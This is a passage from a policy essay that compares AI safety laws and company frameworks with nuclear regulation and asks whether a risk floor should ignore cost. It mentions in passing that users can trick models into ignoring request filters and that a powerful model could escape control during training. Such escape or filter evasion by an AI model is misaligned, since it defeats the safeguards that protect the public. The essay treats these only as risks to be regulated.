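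This ban was the closest the bill came to a floor, but it probably still allowed cost to be considered. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". A reasonable person might accept more risk from a model that could help develop new medicines than from one that wrote advertisements, and might consider what a safer version would cost. The June draft contained the same ban, so cost could have been a factor even before Wiener changed the standard of care.

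The phrase "unreasonable risk" does not by itself settle whether cost can be considered. In ordinary English, the NRC's "no undue risk" means almost the same as "no unreasonable risk", and the D.C. Circuit excluded cost from the NRC's standard. Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 to require the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". SB 1047 had no such phrase, and its other duties came from negligence law, so a California judge would have had good reason to consider cost.

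The bill would not have required advance approval of a model either, and the committee stressed in its analysis that the bill did not create a licensing regime. The state's Attorney General could ask a court to stop a release, but could obtain civil penalties from a developer for unsafe practices only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The AI company Anthropic had requested this limit on penalties. Brookings called it the most significant amendment and said it greatly reduced the bill's protective power.

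Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

### California's law on published plans

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

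In its framework, a large frontier developer must explain how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. The law doesn't limit how high the thresholds may be or how much risk may remain, and it doesn't ban releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The legislature wrote that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers "taking due care".

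A company must keep the promises in its framework, but it may withdraw them. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until two outside laboratories have tested the safeguards. If the company releases such a model without those tests, it breaks the law. But it could instead remove the requirement from its framework, release the model, and publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. The justification must not be materially misleading, but it does not have to persuade a regulator. The company may write that a competitor was about to overtake it.

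The fine might not be a strong deterrent to a company considering breaking its promise. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for a model that cost over $100 million to train.

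SB 53 makes it harder to lower a standard secretly. Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework, and the law prohibits retaliation against an employee responsible for managing these risks who reports a violation. The law also leaves other legal duties in place, so a developer whose model injures someone may still face a negligence claim. The main substantive minimum for an AI developer in California is therefore reasonable care, a standard that takes cost into account and that courts usually apply only after the harm.

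### New York's lost sentence

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally went further. It provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, from certain weapons or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could ask a court to block a release and seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

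The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) put this ban first among the differences between the New York bill and California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised New York's approach because it would provide "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The Senate received the amendment in January (New York State Senate, 2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It replaced the entire original text with one that closely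 follows California's law and does not contain the ban.

Hochul had a point about specificity, because a company could not tell from the words "unreasonable risk" how much risk was too much. The legislature could have addressed this by stating a level of risk or by telling an agency to set one, but it removed the limit instead.

The amended Act still contains one flat prohibition. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's expenses. The statement includes the company's address, owners and contact details. The Act has no provision that bars a developer from operating in the state on the ground that its model is too dangerous.

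New York is stricter than California in other respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $3 million for violations after the first. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The Act lets that office implement the existing duties and consider further reporting and publication requirements. A company would have a strong argument that this does not let the office set a maximum level of risk.

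### Exempting small firms

All these American texts exempt smaller companies, but none allows a covered company to meet a weaker standard because it cannot afford the full one. The exemptions therefore limit who must meet the minimum without letting cost lower it.

An exemption can still leave the public unprotected if it is not based on risk. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains an equally powerful model must publish basic information about it, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it does not need a framework. Revenue affects how easily a company can pay for compliance, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's model is. The California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models might one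 day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

SB 1047 used the cost of training, which follows danger more closely but changes with the price of computing. If 10^26 operations cost $120 million one year and $60 million the next, a developer could train the same model in the second year without being covered. Brookings explains that the bill's drafters added the cost test partly so that cheaper computing would not bring small companies under the law. The Atomic Energy Act has no such exemption for a small company that runs a large reactor.

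### Acceptable risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. It also bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. The bans apply regardless of what compliance would cost a company, but they forbid particular uses and do not set a minimum level of safety for AI models.

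Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also design the system to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". The Commission's 2021 proposal used "as far as possible", the phrase that caused the dispute over medical devices. "Technically feasible" seems to exclude the cost of precautions even more clearly, because "technically" refers only to what engineers can do. In US workplace law, "feasible" without that adverb covers what an industry can afford.

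Article 9 is very strict if read literally. If a recruitment program wrongly rejects some disabled applicants, and better training data costing €20 million would halve the errors, the provider would have to obtain the data because doing so is technically possible. A provider would answer that the Act also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and that no company in its field spends so much for such a small improvement. In most cases the provider makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, and national authorities can challenge it later. The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

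The duties for general-purpose models matter more for catastrophic risk. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate that risk, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Article 55 does not state how much risk may remain after mitigation.

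A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, the company must first take further measures, which may include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

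That promise is structured like a floor, because a company may proceed only if it meets a level of safety. However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, define tiers of risk and leave a safety margin, but two companies could set different limits and both comply. The Code doesn't list cost as a reason for accepting a risk, but it also doesn't forbid a company to consider cost when setting its criteria.

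Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, demanding mitigation, restricting or recalling a model, and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it used these powers to reject a company's criteria as too loose, its decisions could gradually create a minimum that companies do not control. But EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately, so a company could argue that a very expensive measure with little benefit was unlawful. The AI Act has no provision like the NRC's "shall always require" that would override this argument when a risk is unacceptable.

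### A ban without a cost test

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, and any with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law.

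A developer could not avoid the bill's ban by showing that compliance was expensive. The Delaney Clause on food additives likewise makes no exception for cost. The bill is stricter than a nuclear safety floor, which allows a company to run a reactor once it is safe enough, because making a design safer would not lift the ban.

Economic arguments would probably shift to the bill's definitions. According to the *Reason* headline, the bill's terms would cover systems that people already use, and a company threatened with closure would press Congress or the new department to interpret "precursor" narrowly. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

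### When a rival is less careful

AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs specified safeguards. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to reduce those safeguards if another developer releases a system with comparably dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

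These conditions prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but they still tie its minimum to that company's behaviour. If OpenAI normally blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 50 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The public would then be less protected, because OpenAI would block fewer dangerous requests while the rival blocked no more than before.

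Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has a looser provision. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argues that the safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies use them.

The reasoning behind both provisions is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get complete instructions for a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company may prevent very little by refusing to give them. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a model that escapes its developer's control creates a separate danger, which a rival's carelessness does not reduce.

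Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose one careless release creates a 10 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds 1 in 1,000. Each of those companies could reasonably call its own contribution minor, but five of them together would raise the total risk by about half.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic made a firmer promise in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. It said it would not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels until it had the matching safeguards, and would pause if they were not ready. A later version already allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed the same level without equivalent protection.

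In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to report regularly on its models' risks, and it kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping alone. The company added that researchers still found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that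 governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet some of the highest security requirements without help.

Some of these reasons concern safety and others concern cost. Uncertain measurements make a fixed threshold less useful, regardless of the cost of compliance. Falling behind competitors is a commercial hardship, even when the company fears losing influence more than losing sales. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a reactor owner could not use that hardship to obtain a lower standard, even if it sincerely believed the industry would be safer with it in the lead.

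### The announcements of November 2026

Nine months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

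On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

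These announcements are evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. Delaying a frontier model for six weeks is expensive, and no statute required Anthropic to do it. But the effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also chose how long to wait and what to improve in the meantime, and it can decide for itself when it has done enough.

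OpenAI's proposal would reduce that freedom if other laboratories accepted it, because one company could no longer change a limit on its own. The laboratories would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. Perplexity also measures ability rather than danger, so the laboratories would still need a way to decide which safeguards were adequate at each limit.

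### Why a company's own limit is not a floor

A company's limit can change and still be a floor, since the NRC also changes its view of adequate protection. Whether it is a floor depends on who changes it and why. The NRC does not pay for safeguards such as flood walls. It may not lower the standard because they are expensive, and people who think it has done so can take it to court. An AI company pays for its own safeguards and may relax them because they are expensive, and outsiders usually have no legal right to make it keep the old limit.

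SB 53 narrows this difference a little, because a large developer in California must follow its published framework until the developer replaces it. A nuclear plant's owner must likewise keep its written commitments to the NRC. But the owner must also meet a legal minimum that it cannot withdraw, while an AI developer in California has no such minimum to meet in addition to its framework.

The companies reply that a developer who holds to a strict limit alone will not reduce the total risk, because customers and investors will move to a less careful competitor, which will build the same system a few months later with weaker safeguards. This could well be true, but it depends on facts that the companies are poorly placed to judge impartially. If a leading developer pauses, its rivals may have less reason to rush, since they are partly racing to keep up with it, and its example may make it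 easier for a legislature to act.

Even if the reply is correct, it is an argument against relying on one company's restraint, and it doesn't show that the abandoned safeguards were unnecessary. The 1970 Senate report on workplace safety made a similar point about careless employers. A reactor owner in the United States has less reason to fear that a careless competitor will undercut it, because the NRC requires adequate protection at every domestic plant.

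## Should an AI regime set a floor that hardship cannot lower, and how could it be written?

A legislature has good reason to set a safety floor for AI that hardship cannot lower, but only against a few catastrophic harms, and only where a regulator can tell with reasonable confidence who falls below it. A cost test works better for other risks. The argument for a floor depends more on how companies behave when they compete, and on how easily they can dispute an estimate, than on the value placed on lives. It needs no unusual view of that value, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies very large spending to prevent a catastrophe.

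### Three proposals

Wasil and colleagues propose affirmative safety, under which developers would have to prove their systems safe and a regulator would set a maximum for each category of risk. Their illustrative maximums include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society had not prepared for. They mention cost-benefit analysis only as a consideration in deciding which problems to prioritize, and they make no exception for a developer that finds the evidence too expensive to produce.

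The examples do not specify the period or activity that the maximum covers. If fifty models a year each carried a 1 in 100,000 risk, the total would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. If the 1 in 100,000 maximum applied to the whole industry each year, each model could carry a risk of only 1 in 5 million. A legislature would have to choose between a per-model and an industry-wide maximum before anyone could say how strict the floor was.

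Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a firmer line in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Regulators would weigh benefits only against risks below that level. The word "reasonable" weakens this rule, because a company could argue that a $1 billion effort was unreasonable. Some of their thresholds would also trigger stronger safeguards instead of a halt.

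*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses cost most explicitly. A regulator could allow more risk where reducing it is expensive, or it could set two thresholds, as many industries do. Above the upper threshold, which acts as the safety floor, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the developer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test from British law. However, the paper does not yet recommend letting any risk threshold decide cases by itself, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

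### The misread safety goals

Some supporters of a numerical floor for AI point to the NRC's safety goals, a 1986 policy statement on how safe reactors should be. One goal is for a reactor to add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer. Wasil and colleagues write that nuclear plants "must" stay within the 0.1 per cent figure, and that designs must show that core damage would occur less often than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also treats the core-damage figure as a requirement for designs.

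The goals were never licensing limits. In the policy statement, quoted in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Commission warned that they did not replace the regulations and were not meant "as a sole basis for licensing decisions". In 1990 it added that the estimates were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements, though it called the core-damage figure a useful benchmark for judging regulations. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the statement "was not a regulation" and had mainly influenced the guidelines for backfits. The NRC therefore used these figures largely in the second tier, but the AI papers present them as the floor.

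*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) also gets the quantity wrong. It says a developer must show a less than 0.1 per cent chance of increasing cancer risks for residents, but the real goal limits the size of the increase rather than its probability. If 2 people in every 1,000 die of cancer each year, a reactor should add no more than 2 deaths per million people.

The NRC could have adopted binding numerical limits. In 1980 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed two figures for each risk, an upper limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. Owners would then have made further improvements that cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death. This resembles the two-threshold design that Koessler and colleagues describe. More recently, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*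 (2024), a proposed rule for new reactor types would have made risk metrics a formal licensing requirement for the first time.

The AI proposals could still be right despite this mistake, because other regulators do use numerical limits. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But the mistake obscures a better use of the nuclear example. In 1989 the advisory committee recommended that the NRC ask whether plants as a class met the goals, and revise its regulations if they did not. Koessler and colleagues, who describe the NRC's practice correctly, recommend a similar approach for AI, which is to use a risk threshold to decide which model capabilities require which safeguards, and then check the capabilities and safeguards.

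### The case for ignoring hardship

AI companies serve customers all over the world, so their products can do harm anywhere. Someone who dies in an epidemic that terrorists started with a model's help may never have used the model, owned the company's shares or voted in the country that regulates it. Such a person gains little or nothing from the risk, and the developer's financial trouble is no reason to impose more of it. This argument is weaker when a safety requirement would impose costs on society, because outsiders may bear some of those costs too.

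Competition is another reason to set a floor. Hastings-Woodhouse expects it to undermine even perfectly worded company commitments, and sees a single set of thresholds for pausing as one advantage of a government-run AI project. A statutory floor would also give private developers a common threshold, at least within one country.

A compulsory cost test would also apply to every competitor. But if it counted the business that a developer loses by waiting, it would be most lenient when competition was closest. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $50 million when it is far ahead and $2 billion when a rival is about to overtake it. The danger to the public is the same in both cases, but the safety benefit would have to be forty times larger to justify the delay in the second. Most of the $2 billion would go to the rival, so it is not a cost to society.

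Koessler and colleagues identify a related problem in measuring the risk a model adds. Suppose two developers each have a model whose release would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster through the same kind of misuse. If each assumes the other will release, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk. Both then release, and the public faces a risk that neither developer would have defended alone. To prevent this, the law has to specify the baseline, for example by telling the regulator to ignore comparable models that rivals have released or are about to release.

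Regulators should give money already spent on training no more weight than the money spent on the half-built reactor in *Power Reactor*. Officials may still hesitate to make a company waste $2 billion. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) before training begins, after the first stage of training, before internal use and before the model gains new permissions. An early refusal would save most of the money. Even after a late refusal, the developer would usually be better off than the owner of a condemned reactor, because the developer could add safeguards and apply again.

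### The case against

Delaying an AI model can lead to deaths. A model might speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 people a year, so holding it back for six months would mean 5,000 more deaths. The delay would save an expected 100,000 lives if it removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that killed 100 million people, but if it removed only a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would save an expected 1,000 and do more harm than good. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones found that people might accept far more existential risk for an AI that greatly lengthened their lives than for one that only made them richer.

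This is an AI version of the objection that ignoring cost can kill more people than it saves. It is a good reason to reserve the floor for risks so large that hardly any benefit could outweigh them, and to judge smaller risks by a cost test. But a developer's revenue would be a poor measure of benefits in that test because, as Koessler and colleagues note, it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

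Foreign AI developers may not have to meet the floor, and careless ones can take customers from a developer in California. A nuclear plant in Ohio does not face this competition from reactors abroad. A country can bar a foreign model from its market, but it cannot easily stop people elsewhere from using the model to attack it. An international agreement will also be hard to reach. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare the two technologies. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would distrust an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead.

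The argument from foreign rivals depends on whether releasing a model at home would stop the developer abroad. Suppose the domestic model carries a 2 in 1,000 risk of disaster and the foreign one 5 in 1,000. If the domestic release persuades the foreign developer to give up, the total risk falls from 5 in 1,000 to 2. If the foreign developer carries on, it rises to about 7. A domestic company has a strong incentive to predict the first outcome, so it should not make the decision. A legislature that fears losing a race could let the head of government waive the floor for a few months at a time and publish the reasons. The developer could not excuse itself, and the public would know that the model was below the standard.

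A harder objection is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce a figure like 1 in 100,000. If testers see no failure in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of a catastrophe. Attackers also do not behave like random tests, because they keep looking for a request that works.

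A regulator can instead build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a disaster. Suppose ten groups a year would use an AI model to attempt a biological attack, and each would have a 1 in 100 chance of success with the model's full help and no chance without it. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 10. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of these attempts reduce it to 1 in 1,000, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 requires stopping 99.99 per cent. If only one group would try, stopping 99.9 per cent is enough to reach 1 in 100,000. The developer may know how well its safeguards work, but the government is more likely to know how many groups there are, so neither can do the calculation properly alone.

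These inputs are uncertain, and a company near the limit will prefer the lower estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator check the estimates itself or require several outside assessors, each estimating one step without seeing how the answer affects the total. Raman and colleagues would leave a margin and accept "good, not perfect" thresholds. If a test estimated the extra help a model gives attackers at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 3 to 13, and the limit were 10, the model would undergo more testing instead of being approved.

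Finally, a floor that nobody can meet is a ban. Miotti supports affirmative safety but admits that experts do not know how to demonstrate it. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that full safety cases are not yet possible for models far more advanced than those of 2025, and accepts that pauses are therefore likely. A legislature may reasonably want to ban a model that could escape human control, but it should say so openly, as the sponsors of the proposed superintelligence ban have done, rather than leave a regulator to discover that no application can succeed. A floor that applies only above stated capability levels is much narrower than a ban on AI. A developer could still meet it by removing the dangerous capability or by restricting access to a few laboratories.

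### Would cost-benefit analysis demand as much?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. He also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. His model supports spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI risk, even if people care nothing about future generations. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion a year.

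The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They estimate that measures costing less than $400 billion could reduce the risk of catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, this would save an expected 330,000 lives. At the NRC's value of $9 million per life, the benefit is about $3 trillion, counting only Americans alive today.

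Both results depend on the money reducing the risk, which is much less certain than the value of a life. They also concern national spending, so a regulator cannot use them to decide whether to demand a particular safeguard. The table compares a floor of 1 in 100,000 with a cost-benefit test for a $500 million safeguard that would remove the whole risk.

| Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Value of removing the risk | Floor | Cost-benefit test |
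|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | $9 billion | Requires it | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $9 million | Requires it | Fails |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | $90 million | Does not require it | Fails |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | $9 billion | Does not require it | Passes |

For the largest disasters, ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires as much as the floor does, and sometimes more. The floor is harder to defend in the second row, where it requires spending $500 million to prevent one expected death. A floor limited to disasters with millions of victims would mostly avoid that result.

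The table assumes that everyone agrees on the probability. If a developer persuades the regulator that the chance in the first row is 1 in 1 million, the safeguard fails the cost test and also drops out of the floor, so a floor that ignores cost can still be weakened by a low estimate of risk. A floor written in terms of capabilities and safeguards is less vulnerable to this, because testers can be more confident about whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen than anyone can be about how often novices will try.

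### A floor for an invented developer

Tarn, an invented company, has spent $2 billion training a model that may be able to help novices make biological weapons. The law that applies to it has four main provisions:

1. A developer may not use or release a model above the stated capability levels until the regulator finds that its safeguards provide adequate protection against the listed catastrophic harms.
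2. In making that finding, the regulator may not consider the cost of compliance, money already spent, the developer's finances or its position against competitors.
3. The regulator must require every measure that adequate protection needs, and may require others whose benefits justify their costs.
4. If several measures would provide adequate protection, the developer may choose among them.

The second provision expressly excludes cost from consideration, as the Toxic Substances Control Act now does. This avoids the dispute that the Atomic Energy Act left to the courts by not addressing cost.

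To sort a proposed measure, the regulator asks whether Tarn's model could be adequately safe without it.

| Measure | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the model's weights | First | A thief could remove the other safeguards |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | First | Without tests, nobody knows which safeguards the model needs |
| A second outside audit | Usually second | It adds confidence to a finding that already has support |
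| Faster incident reporting | Usually second | It improves a duty that already exists |

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Tarn must therefore secure them even if it has little money left. But research that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. If adequate protection requires that level of security, the government can provide the help or the regulator can refuse permission. The regulator must not treat Tarn's lack of money as a reason to accept weaker security.

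Testing does not itself make the model safer, but it is in the first tier because the regulator needs the results as a basis for its finding. Tarn should also test the model before using it internally, because Hastings-Woodhouse notes that thieves could steal an internal model and that a powerful one could escape control even during training.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw, the first audit misses one flaw in five, and a second audit would find half of the flaws the first missed. The second audit then has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise remain. If such a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the audit is worth $500,000, and the regulator should not order it at a price of $2 million. If the chance of harm is 1 in 100, the audit is worth $5 million, which justifies the price. But if the first auditor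 relied on Tarn's own results, the regulator may have no sound evidence of safety, and a proper audit then belongs in the first tier.

Reporting incidents within 3 days instead of 15 might cost Tarn $300,000 a year in extra staff. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that does $10 million of damage a day until the regulator warns other companies, 12 days' earlier notice is worth $1.2 million a year, so the measure passes. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, adequate protection would require Tarn to report it at once, regardless of cost.

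Tarn can still consider cost when choosing how to meet the first tier. If rebuilding its network for $120 million and moving the model to one isolated data centre for $45 million would protect the weights against the same attackers, it can choose the cheaper option. It can also save money on testing. Raman and colleagues recommend cheap standard question sets for every model, followed by intensive testing by experts if the scores suggest danger.

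Tarn has to be more careful about choosing a cheap filter on users' requests instead of removing dangerous knowledge from the model. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues considered nearly all such filters unreliable, because users could trick a model into ignoring them or retrain the model. If users could get around the filter, the two options are not equivalent, and Tarn may not choose the filter to save money.

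### When a new finding raises the floor

Suppose the regulator approves Tarn's model, and a year later researchers show that a new laboratory tool lets novices complete a step they used to fail. The model has not changed, but the instructions it gives are now much more dangerous.

The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the regulations, and that presumption fits this case well. Under a 1997 Commission memorandum, described in the NRC history, the agency may demand more than the regulations require if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard or shows that a known one is much more likely than thought. Tarn could likewise rely on its approval until the regulator published evidence against it. After that, the regulator would have to raise the standard even if Tarn earned $100 million a month from the model.

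Because Tarn runs the model on its own computers, it can block biology questions within hours, limit them to approved laboratories, or go back to an older model. The regulator should immediately order whichever of these makes the model safe enough, then allow time for a permanent repair. It should not let the unsafe version keep running just because the repair is expensive. If hospitals depend on the model, a sudden shutdown could injure patients. The regulator may consider that danger because it concerns safety, not Tarn's income, and it can let hospitals keep using the model while cutting off everyone else.

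Sometimes the regulator will decide, without new evidence, that the old standard was too weak. The law should allow this but require written reasons. Otherwise the regulator's staff may present a change of mind as the correction of a mistake, as the NRC's staff did over the valves at Byron and Braidwood.

### When the weights are public

If Tarn had published the weights, no order could restore the old level of protection. People in many countries would have copies and could remove the safeguards. The regulator could tell Tarn to stop distributing the model, and tell websites and cloud companies under its authority to remove it. The government could also strengthen other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These steps would reduce the danger, but the model would still be below the floor.

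The regulator therefore has to protect against later discoveries before it allows the release. Raman and colleagues suggest that a model with public weights should stay well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway. Suppose an expert scores 100 and the floor permits scores up to 60. If outsiders could add 15 points over the next three years by retraining the model and attaching new tools, Tarn should publish the weights only if the model scores 45 or less. Tarn could offer a model that scores 55 through its own service and withdraw it if the score approached 60.

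This rule is harsh on open models, which let researchers study a system and small companies adapt it cheaply. A developer will also object that a foreign company has already published something equally capable. That objection is fair if the models are identical, since the second release adds little risk. But Raman and colleagues warn against judging each release by comparison with the last one. If every developer could publish a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the best one available, the danger would double after about fifteen releases, even though no single release would look important.

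If Tarn followed the rules at the time, it should not pay a fine for a release that later proves too dangerous, and a fine would not get the weights back. Tarn should still have to help limit the damage, and its earlier approval should not give it the right to publish the next version.

### The rules behind the word "adequate"

In 1990 the NRC's commissioners described adequate protection as a "case by case finding" that depends on the plant, the site and the whole body of regulations. The agency could manage without a definition because it had hundreds of detailed requirements. Even so, NRC (1999) records that several outside groups were asking for a definition. An AI regulator that started with the word "adequate" but no such body of rules would have little to enforce except its own opinion, and a developer could fairly complain that it did not know what to build.

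A safety floor would mean little until the regulator defined which harms count. Koessler and colleagues list several choices: whether the limit covers one kind of disaster or all of them together, how long after release a harm still counts, whether harms anywhere in the world count, and whether to include indirect effects such as lost jobs. These choices affect how strict a given number is. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a developer had to keep each of three risks below 100 in a million, rather than their total, the limit would be about three times looser.

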